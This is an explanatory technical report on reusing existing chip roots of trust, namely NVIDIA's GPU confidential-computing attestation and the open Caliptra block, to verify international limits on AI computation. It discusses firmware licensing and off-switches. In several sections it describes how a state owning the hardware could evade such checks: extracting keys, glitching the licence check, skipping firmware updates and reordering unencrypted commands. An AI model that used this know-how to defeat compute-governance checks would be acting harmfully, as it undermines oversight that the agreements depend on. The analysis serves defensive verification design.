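# Building on existing hardware roots of trust to shorten AI chip verification programs

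## What a root of trust does and what a treaty would ask of it

AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies and states train and run large AI models. An international agreement to limit that work would need verification, a way for each member to judge whether the others comply. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites the last years of the Cold War, when new methods of checking missiles widened the range of deals governments could accept and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. It concludes that states could not verify rules on AI computation in data centres today, but probably could within a few years with a serious effort.

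Chips could supply part of the evidence by signing statements about themselves. These statements might give a foreign inspector proof of where a chip is and what it has computed, without the inspector having to read the owner's models or data. New security hardware for this purpose is slow to build. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that significant changes to chip design could take several years to reach production, while the stock of chips without any such mechanism keeps growing. Some proposals therefore start from security components that chips and servers already contain. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes one of them, a firmware off-switch that relies on existing chip security hardware, as the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed switch. The main candidates for reuse are confidential-computing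 firmware on GPUs, which isolates code and data in use from the machine's operator; Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that designers can build into their chips; and the trusted platform module (TPM), a standardised server component that stores keys and signs reports on how the machine started.

Verification need not rely on chips alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chip, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In its comparison, the on-chip layer gives the clearest view of what a chip does but has severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers.

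### Signatures, hashes and the first code a chip runs

A root of trust relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, public-key signatures and hash functions. In a public-key signature scheme, a device holds a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. The device combines a message with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, but cannot use the key to produce a new signature. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 or 384 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a very different hash, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A verifier can therefore recognise a firmware image of many megabytes from a hash of a few dozen bytes.

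The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power goes off. Much of it runs before the operating system, so whoever controls the firmware can often alter whatever runs later. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) studies trusted execution environments, the isolated regions of a chip on which confidential computing depends, and describes the usual order at power-on. Code in read-only memory (ROM) on the processor runs first and loads firmware that initialises the machine's memory and peripherals. The firmware then loads a bootloader, which finds and starts the operating system's kernel, and applications start last.

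A corrupt boot stage can load a corrupt successor and record it as sound. Each stage must therefore be checked by the one before it, and the chain starts with code that nothing checks. That code, with the circuits and keys it depends on, is the root of trust, the small part of a chip that everyone assumes behaves correctly. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* gives two definitions. One describes highly reliable components that must be secure by design. The other, "a starting point that is implicitly trusted", is more useful for a treaty because it does not require the starting point to be reliable or secure. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, similarly distinguishes trust, a choice that one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system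 itself.

Two start-up procedures build on the root of trust. In secure boot the chip runs only firmware that carries a signature from an approved key. The ROM checks the signature on the next stage and refuses to start it if the check fails. In measured boot the chip records a hash of each piece of firmware before running it, and does not by itself block anything. The hashes, which engineers call measurements, commonly accumulate in a protected register by the rule

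new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software that runs later can add to the register, but it has no practical way to bring back the value that a clean start would have left there.

Birkholz and colleagues describe an example device with three layers. The ROM measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. The final evidence contains claims about the bootloader, signed by the ROM, and claims about the kernel, signed by the bootloader. The design must prevent the bootloader from altering the claims about itself. No layer measures the ROM, so an outside party called an endorser, normally the manufacturer, asserts that the ROM is sound.

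Secure boot lets the holder of the approved key decide what software may run, but nobody outside the machine learns anything from it. Measured boot produces a record that a remote party can use to decide for itself whether the software is acceptable, if the record arrives unaltered. Attestation exists to deliver that record.

### One attestation, step by step

An attestation is a report on a device's identity and state that the device signs so that a remote party can check it. The prover is the state or company whose chips are being examined, and the verifier is the party that wants evidence of compliance. Details vary by product, but the exchange between prover and verifier generally runs as follows.

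1. The verifier draws a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the device. Without the nonce a prover could record one good report in January and replay it all year. This step assumes that the prover cannot predict the number and that the verifier never uses one twice.

2. The device assembles a report that contains its measurements, its firmware versions and the nonce. The verifier has to assume that the root of trust measured correctly, and that the measurements cover everything that affects the device's behaviour. Gloria Z considers gaps in coverage perhaps the likeliest way for such a system to fail, and cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI design in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed the same weakness. Feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments can all change what a program does, so the measurement has to include them. It also describes the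 machine at start-up. An attacker who takes over the kernel an hour later may leave the record untouched.

3. The device signs the report with its attestation key, a private key that the hardware protects. The assumption is that the key has never left the device. Anyone with a copy can sign a report with any contents, and needs no chip to do so.

4. The device returns the report and signature with a chain of certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. Each certificate in the chain carries a signature from the key one level up, and the chain ends at a root certificate of the manufacturer, which the verifier already holds. The verifier checks every link and then uses the device's public key to check the report. All this assumes that the manufacturer certified only keys inside genuine chips, and that nobody else can use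 the manufacturer's own signing keys.

5. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good hashes for approved firmware. It has to have the right list, and it has to know what the firmware on the list does. A matching hash shows which file the device loaded; whether that file is harmless is a separate matter. To tie the hash to readable source code, someone must rebuild the file from source and obtain identical bytes, which Gloria Z notes is not yet the usual practice. The list also ages. When researchers find a flaw in a firmware version, the verifier has to stop accepting that version at once.

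If every assumption holds, the verifier knows that a device with a certified key started with approved firmware and could answer when challenged. It does not know which country the device is in or what the device computed after it started. Location attestation is signed evidence that a particular chip is within a stated area, and usage attestation is signed evidence of what a chip computed, or how much. The verifier also needs a list of the chips that should answer, because an undeclared chip never receives a challenge.

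### Commercial protection and treaty-grade protection

Companies routinely run exchanges of this kind, mostly for owners who want the protection to work. A December 2024 publication from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that helps deter theft by allowing only legitimate firmware and operating systems. CNAS's earlier study *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) adds that Google remotely checks whether anyone has compromised the chips in its own data centres. In both cases, the hardware's owner would be the victim of a successful attack.

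Commercial designers do sometimes have to protect a device against its owner. Many multiplayer games use a TPM to stop players from cheating on their own computers, as CNAS mentions. Birkholz and colleagues include, as one of their ordinary uses, a manufacturer hiding a machine-learning model from the customer who bought the device. But these owners have little money and not much at stake. Gloria Z describes the adversary in confidential computing as a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners. Under a treaty, the adversary is a state that wants to train powerful models in secret. It has its own intelligence services, access to the data centre before any inspector arrives, and possibly leverage over chip vendors.

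Protection is treaty-grade if it is strong enough to rely on when a state owns the hardware and wants to cheat, and neither side trusts the other's suppliers. A state that owns the hardware can open the package, probe the circuits and try to read out the attestation key. If it wants to cheat, it will look for anything the measurements do not cover. A side that distrusts the manufacturer cannot rely on the certificate chain or the reference values, because the manufacturer normally provides both. CNAS states that commercial versions of these technologies typically do not aim to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues add that using these technologies for verification would increase the danger by making the components a much more attractive target.

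Some agreements make each state both prover and verifier, so a single government often has the concerns of both roles. As verifier, a state worries that its rival has copied a key, or that a supplier under the rival's jurisdiction has certified false keys. As prover, it worries that a reporting channel might leak military or commercial secrets, or that a foreign government might use an enforcement function to shut down the state's own chips. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency developed for telecommunications with built-in access for government agencies. Objections to the loss of privacy and to weaknesses in the technology kept it from being widely adopted.

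Firms in the United States and allied countries design and manufacture most advanced AI chips, so a state outside that group would have to accept a rival's hardware both as evidence about others and as a monitor on itself. Inspecting the finished chips would only partly solve this problem. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check a chip's integrity from design through fabrication and finds that no single technique protects well enough. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) instead proposes new AI chip mechanisms that would be fully open source, auditable by every party, and robust to tampering by states.

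### Three adversarial settings

The protection a chip needs depends on how much an attacker will spend and how much they fear discovery. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

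A treaty between rivals seems to belong mainly in the covertly adversarial setting. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even in the worst case members of an agreement would want any evasion to stay hidden. It borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: the threat of discovery deters cheating when

p × C > G,

where p is the probability of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the expected gain. Scale can help the verifier here. Suppose inspectors had only a 1 per cent chance of noticing each altered chip, and that these chances were independent. A state that altered 300 chips would then face a chance of about 95 per cent that inspectors noticed at least one. The sum looks much worse for the verifier if one hidden success is enough, for instance if a single stolen key lets the prover forge reports for as long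 as it likes.

A state about to leave the agreement may stop caring about discovery, which moves it into the openly adversarial setting. This is the hardest case for an off-switch, which has to work against an owner who no longer hides the attack. The case is easier for evidence. Baker and colleagues observe that the other members could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and chips that stop reporting would be such a refusal.

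The settings also call for different hardware. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident hardware, which shows that someone has interfered with it, could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. A verifier that cannot send inspectors needs something closer to tamper-proof hardware, which prevents any relevant attacker from interfering successfully.

### The case for reuse in five premises

Reuse is attractive partly for economic reasons. Gloria Z points out that many AI companies already use trusted execution environments to sell privacy, and that their customers' software checks attestations much as a treaty auditor would. Governments could add a verification checklist to infrastructure that companies have their own reasons to build. This would speed progress toward a treaty only if five premises hold. The first four concern whether the evidence would be good enough, and the fifth concerns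 whether reuse would provide it sooner.

1. Existing components already provide identity, measurement and signed reports. CNAS asserts something close to this when it lists AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA as sellers of chips with many of the necessary features.

2. Engineers can extend those functions to location and usage. O'Gara and colleagues sketch both extensions: a chip could sign replies to timed messages from a server at a known place, and protected counters could record how many arithmetic operations it performs.

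3. Both sides can accept who controls the keys and the designs. Without that acceptance, a technically perfect report convinces only the supplier's friends.

4. The protection survives a state that owns the hardware. The state may have years to study the chips, and its laboratories may take apart as many as it can afford to lose.

5. The reused part would otherwise hold up the schedule. A programme finishes when its slowest task finishes. If that task is the hardening of chips against tampering, which CNAS calls the primary technical challenge in an effort of 18 months to four years, ready-made attestation saves work without necessarily bringing the completion date forward.

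## What GPU confidential-computing firmware can already prove

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already carry out most of the exchange that an inspector could use to identify a chip and its firmware. The company introduced GPU confidential computing with its Hopper generation (H100 and H200), kept it in Blackwell (B200 and B300), and now offers a third version with Rubin. Before sending its model or its users' data to a rented machine, an AI developer can obtain signed evidence that the machine is in this protected state.

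Two detailed accounts explain what happens inside the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) is NVIDIA's own description of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) is an outside reconstruction by a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University. Because NVIDIA has published no full specification and keeps the firmware closed, the team instrumented NVIDIA's open-source drivers on an H100 server, intercepted calls from the closed-source software, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

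### From the fused key to the signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key into each GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes the private key to software, firmware or the host system.

At power-on, a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor runs its boot ROM, which authenticates the processor's firmware. On some boards, a separate Microchip security controller also checks that firmware. NVIDIA's driver, running on the CPU, then supplies two firmware images for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the GPU and manages its resources. The Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature on one image and starts it, and that image then checks and starts the other.

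Another processor, SEC2, verifies signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory after use. Gu and colleagues could not determine how the GSP hands over to SEC2 or which processor produces the attestation report. According to an NVIDIA talk, the Foundation Security Processor produces it, but according to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues think the difference does not matter for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. A state that wanted to review the design before relying on it would still need to know which processor produces the report.

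The GPU signs reports with an attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware and certifies with its fused key. Changing the measured firmware therefore changes the attestation key. An attacker who extracted only the attestation key from a GPU with flawed firmware should not be able to sign reports for the repaired version.

NVIDIA's scheme also requires a CPU that supports Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). These features create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host's operating system and administrators cannot read it. The driver inside the virtual machine exchanges keys with the GPU, and the two derive session keys (44 on an H100). They encrypt the data they send each other because it passes through shared memory that anyone in control of the host can read.

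In protected mode the GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main register window and found that 1,042 still returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do, and the researchers ask the company to explain why they remain accessible.

When a verifier requests attestation, the GPU returns a report with 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Five certificates connect the report to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of that root, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one, and checks NVIDIA's online service for revoked certificates in the chain. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and for the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware, and fails the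 GPU if any measurement does not match them.

Most customers don't need to do this comparison themselves. NVIDIA (2026) offers a remote attestation service that, under its current terms, compares a device's evidence with NVIDIA's known-good values and returns a signed pass or fail report. Intel's Trust Authority service (Intel, 2026) adds a check of the CPU. It verifies the evidence from the confidential virtual machine, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and puts both results into one signed token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel also supports a local GPU verifier that avoids the live call, but it still gets its known-good values and revocation data from NVIDIA. A treaty body could therefore run its own servers and still depend on NVIDIA for the known-good values, and NVIDIA would also control the signing keys.

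### What the evidence covers and what it leaves out

A sample token in Intel's documentation lists what a verifier receives for each Blackwell GPU, including the hardware model, a unique device identifier, and the driver and VBIOS versions. It also records whether secure boot is on, debugging is off, the nonce matches, and the measurements agree with the reference values. In the sample, the device's certificate chain expires at the end of the year 9999, while the certificates on the reference values expire in 2027. A chip's identity certificate can outlast the product's commercial life, but somebody has to keep publishing the reference values that verifiers use to check the chip.

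The GPU part of the token has no field for the program the GPU ran, the model it trained or the number of operations it performed. It also does not record the GPU's location, which NVIDIA handles in a separate product, Fleet Intelligence.

The CPU supplies some of what is missing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier receiving the GPU report together with a signed TDX statement that contains a measurement of the virtual machine. The hash of the virtual machine's image identifies the training program if the image contains only that fixed program and can run nothing else, but if the image contains an ordinary operating system that fetches programs later, the hash identifies only the operating system. Commercial users mostly want flexibility, so a treaty would probably have to specify a locked-down image. Even then, the hash would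 not show how long the program ran or on what data. Proposals for workload certificates try to fill that gap.

The two pieces of evidence also come from separate devices. Intel's client software collects them independently and submits them together, so a verifier must rely on that software to infer that this GPU serves this virtual machine. It can do so only if the CPU's measurement covers the software and the verifier has approved it.

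A harder problem is that treaty verification changes the parties' roles. In a commercial cloud, the customer controls the virtual machine and distrusts the host. The driver in the virtual machine holds the session keys and can fully configure the GPU, which is reasonable when the customer is the party that needs protection. Under a treaty, the prover may control both the host and the virtual machine. NVIDIA describes a reference design for confidential containers in which a key broker releases a model's decryption key only after attestation succeeds. This helps an owner keep the model secret, but it does not stop the same owner from loading an undeclared model with its own key. The foreign verifier benefits only if it decides which virtual-machine images are acceptable and receives the evidence directly, because it could not rely on a check run inside the prover's own virtual machine.

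Independent testing has also found weaknesses in the channel between the two devices. Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of data transfer on the H100. Messages from the driver to the GSP have encrypted contents, but their headers and queue positions are unencrypted. Someone in control of the host could change those positions to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers count this as a partial loss of integrity and recommend encrypting the metadata too. Most of the weaknesses they found leak information to the host, which matters little to a verifier if the host belongs to the prover. Changing the order of commands matters more, because a verifier who approved a program wants it to run as written. The researchers could not assess one of the six paths, which carries training data, model weights and the programs themselves. Those transfers are made by CUDA, NVIDIA's main programming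 platform, whose runtime and user-mode driver are closed-source.

Running in protected mode appears to reduce performance only modestly. In an NVIDIA test on its HGX B300 system with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the number and length of requests. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, which is near the favourable end of that range. The test measured inference, the running of a finished model, but training would be at least as important to verify under a treaty.

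### Eight GPUs, one rack and a training cluster

An attestation covers the devices in one protected domain. A domain can include up to eight GPUs on Hopper or Blackwell, and a Rubin domain holds 72. Of those first two, only Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs.

| Configuration | GPUs in one protected domain | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | None within the domain |
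| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell HGX, multi-GPU mode | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

At first, Hopper supported one confidential GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added the Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight GPUs of a server to one virtual machine. The mode encrypts only PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU. Traffic over NVLink, the much faster connection among the GPUs, stays unencrypted to preserve speed. NVIDIA extended attestation to the four switches that carry this traffic, so a verifier can check their configuration, but this doesn't rule out someone tapping or altering the signals between the GPUs and switches. Blackwell protects those signals for up to eight GPUs by encrypting NVLink.

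NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing now supports workloads that run on several GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the encrypted eight-GPU mode in August 2025, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it had put encrypted NVLink with combined CPU and GPU attestation into production on B200 systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from April 2026, was therefore already out of date when it described the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation of current GPU confidential computing. Ansari took the ​claim from earlier work by Petrie and colleagues, who added that NVIDIA had suggested including such support in its next generation, which has since arrived.

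The error is understandable, because the documents were not all updated at the same time. NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 list the B200 in single-GPU mode only, although the August 2025 white paper already covered multi-GPU use. Another Blackwell feature, direct encryption of the PCIe link in hardware, has taken even longer to arrive. Gu and colleagues found from the notes for driver 590 that both Hopper and Blackwell still routed data through the shared buffer, and Linux first supported the hardware method in kernel 6.19, in February 2026. A treaty negotiator who wants to know what a chip can prove should check the driver's release notes as well as the chip's specification.

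Rubin extends the security domain from a server to a rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links among them. VentureBeat reports that no earlier platform protected CPUs, GPUs and NVLink together at this scale. NVIDIA also now offers a "bare-metal" form of confidential computing, in which the customer controls the whole machine instead of a virtual one. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, reports that NVIDIA announced this form on 21 October 2026 for existing Grace Blackwell racks. If so, some rack-scale systems already in data centres could gain protection without new hardware. Super Protocol adds that bare-metal customers must build and harden the operating system and everything above it. A verifier therefore has much more prover-built software to examine.

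Ansari's broader concern about scale still holds after the correction. NVIDIA is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a system of 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 380 racks. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that Google's planned A5X service allows for up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site and 960,000 across several. The 80,000 GPUs at a single site would fill more than 1,100 racks, or 10,000 of the older eight-GPU servers. One training run need not fill a whole system, but these sizes show how many separate domains a verifier might face.

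Collecting so many reports would not be difficult. Intel's service accepts eight GPUs per request, so 80,000 GPUs would need 10,000 requests, a small load for a cloud service. Connecting the reports is harder. Each one describes one server or rack at one moment, usually start-up, so a thousand valid reports would not show whether the racks worked on one large model or a thousand small ones. Traffic between racks leaves the protected domain through network cards, which confidential computing treats as untrusted, so the software at each end has to encrypt it. That software could also record which racks exchanged data and include the record in a signed statement, but someone would have to write software that does this, and the verifier would have to approve it for every machine in the cluster.

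### What a firmware update could add

NVIDIA has already shown that an update can give installed chips a new security function. Hopper owners obtained the eight-GPU mode by installing new start-up firmware, driver 570 or later, and CUDA 12.8. The GSP's firmware is especially easy to replace, because NVIDIA ships it with ordinary driver releases and the GPU loads it each time it starts. New firmware also has a new hash, so a verifier could tell from attestation reports which GPUs were running it.

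Offline licensing is the best-known proposal for using this route. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, described a version in 2024. According to Ansari's summary, a GPU under their scheme drops to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. The RAND researchers compare the scheme with Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to switch on features already present in a processor. Petrie's firmware off-switch uses the same idea.

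*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* details the licence loop for dedicated circuits, and firmware could follow the same steps. The chip generates a nonce, which its owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer returns a signed licence for that nonce. The chip checks the signature against a public key it already holds and, if the signature is valid, adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the chip stops when none is left. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Each licence works for only one nonce, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

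The chip needs no internet connection, since the owner can carry the nonce and the licence on a storage device. The chip also stops by default if it receives no new licence, so an issuer can stop it by withholding the next one, even if it is in an unknown, shielded building that a "stop" signal could not reliably reach.

The scheme would give the issuer some evidence about usage as well. If the issuer has granted a chip allowances g₁, g₂, …, gₖ over its lifetime, the number of operations n that the chip has performed satisfies

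n ≤ g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ,

provided that nobody has bypassed the check. This is an upper limit on the amount of computation, and it says nothing about the purpose.

Counting operations is the difficult part on an existing GPU. The GSP manages the chip's resources but does not carry out the arithmetic, so its firmware would need a reliable count from elsewhere. Kulp and colleagues point to the H100's existing performance counters, which track arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic on the chip's links. NVIDIA turns these counters off in full confidential-computing mode because their readings could reveal what a customer is doing. A separate developer mode restores access to them while keeping the encryption paths active, which suggests that the counters could physically work alongside encryption. New firmware might then read them internally and release only a coarse total.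 Ansari rates this as the cheapest of three metering designs and the weakest against an adversary, because the counters were built for debugging and can be reached through firmware interfaces. A fixed-term licence would avoid the counting problem, but it would limit days of use instead of operations.

A firmware update cannot change the boot code in read-only memory, the fused keys or the circuits. If researchers found a flaw in one generation's boot ROM, every chip of that generation would keep it, and a verifier might have to stop accepting all of them. An update also cannot add a sensor that detects someone opening the package. The licence check would still be in one place, and an attacker could, for instance, disturb the chip's voltage at the instant the processor decides whether a licence is valid. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that firmware designs are open to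 physical attacks on such single points of failure, and for this reason proposes thousands of independent blocks in future chips.

The owner also has to install the update. A GPU with older firmware keeps working, so a state that intended to cheat would have good reason not to update some of its chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur include attempts to return to older software among the attacks that NVIDIA's design should resist, but that protection helps only after an owner has installed the new version. The verifier can require attestation reports showing that declared chips run the licensing firmware, but the update has no effect on undeclared chips sold before the agreement. Firmware licensing is therefore better suited to checking a declared data centre than to disabling hidden chips.

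### Why the GPU's controller is hard to assure

Assuring a component means giving a sceptical reviewer good reason to believe that it does what its designer claims and nothing else. This becomes harder as the component takes on more functions. The GSP is a general-purpose processor that does a lot of routine work. Gu and colleagues found 1,588 types of command in NVIDIA's development kit for the interface through which the driver controls it. A mistake in handling any one of them might let an attacker interfere with the rest of the GSP, including the encryption keys it holds. NVIDIA also updates the GSP's firmware along with its drivers to support new products and fix ordinary faults, and each update gives the reviewer a new program to examine.

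A dedicated security module can be limited to holding a key, recording measurements and signing reports. Its designers can give it separate memory and a few commands, and leave its code unchanged for years. Reviewers can hope to read all of a program that small, or to prove mathematically that it meets its specification, which is called formal verification. Nertney and Mandakolathur name immutability and formal verification as the foundation of a root of trust. The GSP's main firmware cannot be immutable, because NVIDIA has to keep updating it.

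NVIDIA has made partial progress towards separation. SEC2 exists specifically for confidential computing, and the Foundation Security Processor starts before the GSP and checks its firmware. But SEC2 also accepts work from ordinary user programs through the CUDA driver, and it cannot encrypt the signals it sends back, which Gu and colleagues found in unprotected shared memory. NVIDIA's driver code also indicates that from Blackwell onwards SEC2 can start the GSP, which was the Foundation Security Processor's task on Hopper, so a reviewer who had finished with Hopper would have to examine the start-up process again. If a treaty placed licence checks or usage counts in the GSP, its members would be relying on the largest and most frequently changed part of this chain. Placing them in SEC2 or the Foundation Security Processor would leave less code to review, but NVIDIA has published too little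 for outsiders to judge whether those processors have room for the extra work.

### Other manufacturers

All this evidence traces back to NVIDIA's root certificate, so it can authenticate only NVIDIA's devices. AMD's server CPUs can already host the confidential virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues used them in their tests. Ansari notes that AMD's attestation is mainly on the CPU side, which makes it less directly relevant to large-scale training. Google's remote checks on its own chips offer little guidance, because Google is both owner and verifier. A treaty that covered Huawei's accelerators would need an equivalent chain of keys and certificates from Huawei, and the states on the other side would have the same doubts about it that the Chinese government might have about NVIDIA's.

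Shared standards could reduce the work of verifying chips from different makers. Intel and AMD are basing their newer methods of connecting protected devices on common protocols, including the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which NVIDIA's GPUs already use to set up encrypted sessions. If other makers adopted SPDM for their accelerators, one verifier could request measurements from several makers' chips in the same way. Each maker would still have to put a key in every chip and publish reference values for its firmware.

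## Caliptra as an open root of trust inside the chip

Caliptra is a published alternative to closed designs such as NVIDIA's. It consists of a block of circuitry that chip companies can copy into their own processors, the boot code in the block's read-only memory, and the firmware that runs on it. Anyone can read all three. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA launched it in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares data-centre designs. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open chip design, now hosts the code.

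CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the version 2.1 specification, covers CPUs, GPUs, drives, network cards and other data-centre devices. It keeps the block's functions to a minimum so that competing firms can agree on them, and companies are expected to use the code unmodified. In SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, a newsletter article from soon after the launch, Microsoft's Bryan Kelly gave another reason for the narrow scope. He argued that good security technologies weaken over time because people keep putting other functions inside the protected boundary.

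### From a fused secret to a signed report

During manufacture, the chip maker writes a scrambled random seed into the chip's fuses. At each cold start, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the seed with a key built into the circuit and computes the unique device secret. It derives the first identity key from this secret, then erases the secret. Software can tell the hardware to sign something with the identity key, but cannot read the key.

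Caliptra then derives further keys in layers, following an industry standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Each key certifies the next one.

| Key, with its name in the specification | What it depends on | Who or what certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer identity (IDevID) | The device secret | The chip maker |
| Owner identity (LDevID) | The device secret and fuses that the owner can program | Manufacturer identity |
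| First firmware key (AliasFMC) | The previous layer, a hash of the first firmware, and the device's security state | Owner identity |
| Runtime firmware key (AliasRT) | The previous layer and a hash of the runtime firmware | First firmware key |

If s₀ is the secret behind the owner identity, the two firmware layers work roughly as follows:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, H(first firmware) ‖ security state)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, H(runtime firmware)),

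where HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key as a second input. The first firmware passes s₂ to the runtime firmware but withholds s₁, and there is no practical way to compute s₁ from s₂. As on NVIDIA's GPUs, altered firmware gets a different signing key, and the key's certificate reveals the change to a verifier.

The security state records, among other things, whether the chip's debugging port is open. If someone unlocks debugging on a finished chip, the hardware first clears the real secrets and substitutes a well-known dummy value. From version 2.0, each certificate also has two signatures, one conventional and one that should withstand quantum computers. The second matters for identities that may have to last as long as a treaty.

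The owner identity protects against theft of a chip's device secret in the supply chain. Someone who copied that secret at the factory could compute every key that depends on it alone. When the chip arrives, the owner can burn fresh random data into one or both of two 16-byte fuse slots, which gives the chip a new identity that the thief cannot compute. The owner has to register this identity through a channel that the thief cannot intercept, because the thief can still forge the manufacturer identity. Under a treaty the owner is the prover, so the verifier would probably want to be present at registration. A forger would then need both the maker's secret and the owner's fuse data, which would give the verifier some protection unless the maker and the owner worked together.

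These keys cover Caliptra's own firmware, while the surrounding chip's firmware is recorded as hashes. In the simpler of Caliptra's two modes, the chip's boot ROM and Caliptra's start at about the same time, and each stage of the chip's firmware hashes the next stage and sends the hash to Caliptra before running that stage. Caliptra can store at most eight of these hashes before its runtime firmware loads, and a chip that exceeds the limit must disable attestation until the next cold start. Once the runtime firmware has loaded, other parts of the chip can have Caliptra sign reports on the stored hashes, including replies in SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's GPUs already use.

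Caliptra can protect a hash only after receiving it. CHIPS Alliance's threat table lists a chip that sends Caliptra false measurements but gives no countermeasure. A cloud company may accept this risk because it trusts the chip maker's boot code. A foreign verifier would need to examine that code as well as Caliptra's, but the openness of Caliptra does not require the chip maker to publish its boot code.

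### The core block and the 2.x subsystem

Version 1 of Caliptra was only the core, which provides identity, measurement and signed reports. The chip still needed another security processor to control its start-up and install updates. The designers left out update and recovery partly because an attacker with physical access can easily defeat those functions wherever they are implemented, so including them would have added complexity but little security.

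Version 2 kept the core and added an optional subsystem around it. The subsystem has a second processor for the chip maker's own firmware, controllers for the chip's fuses and life-cycle stages, and an interface for receiving replacement firmware from a server. When the subsystem is used, Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip. It checks and measures its own firmware, then a signed list of the chip's other firmware, then the code for the second processor. That processor fetches the remaining firmware and has Caliptra authorise each piece before use.

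The subsystem would suit a verifier better because published code carries out more of the start-up. Each maker still writes its own private firmware for the second processor, but Caliptra measures that firmware before it runs.

*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, gives the size of the complete subsystem as 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 per cent of them for cryptography and key storage. According to *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), the accelerator for quantum-resistant cryptography takes 521,368 gates, nearly a third of the total, while the core's main processor takes only 117,796. The parts of the subsystem outside the core take about 280,000. The design also includes roughly 585 kilobytes of working memory. An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that the early core would occupy well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre-class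 process. Data-centre GPU dies measure around 800 square millimetres, so silicon area is unlikely to stop anyone from including Caliptra.

### Announcements, releases and finished chips

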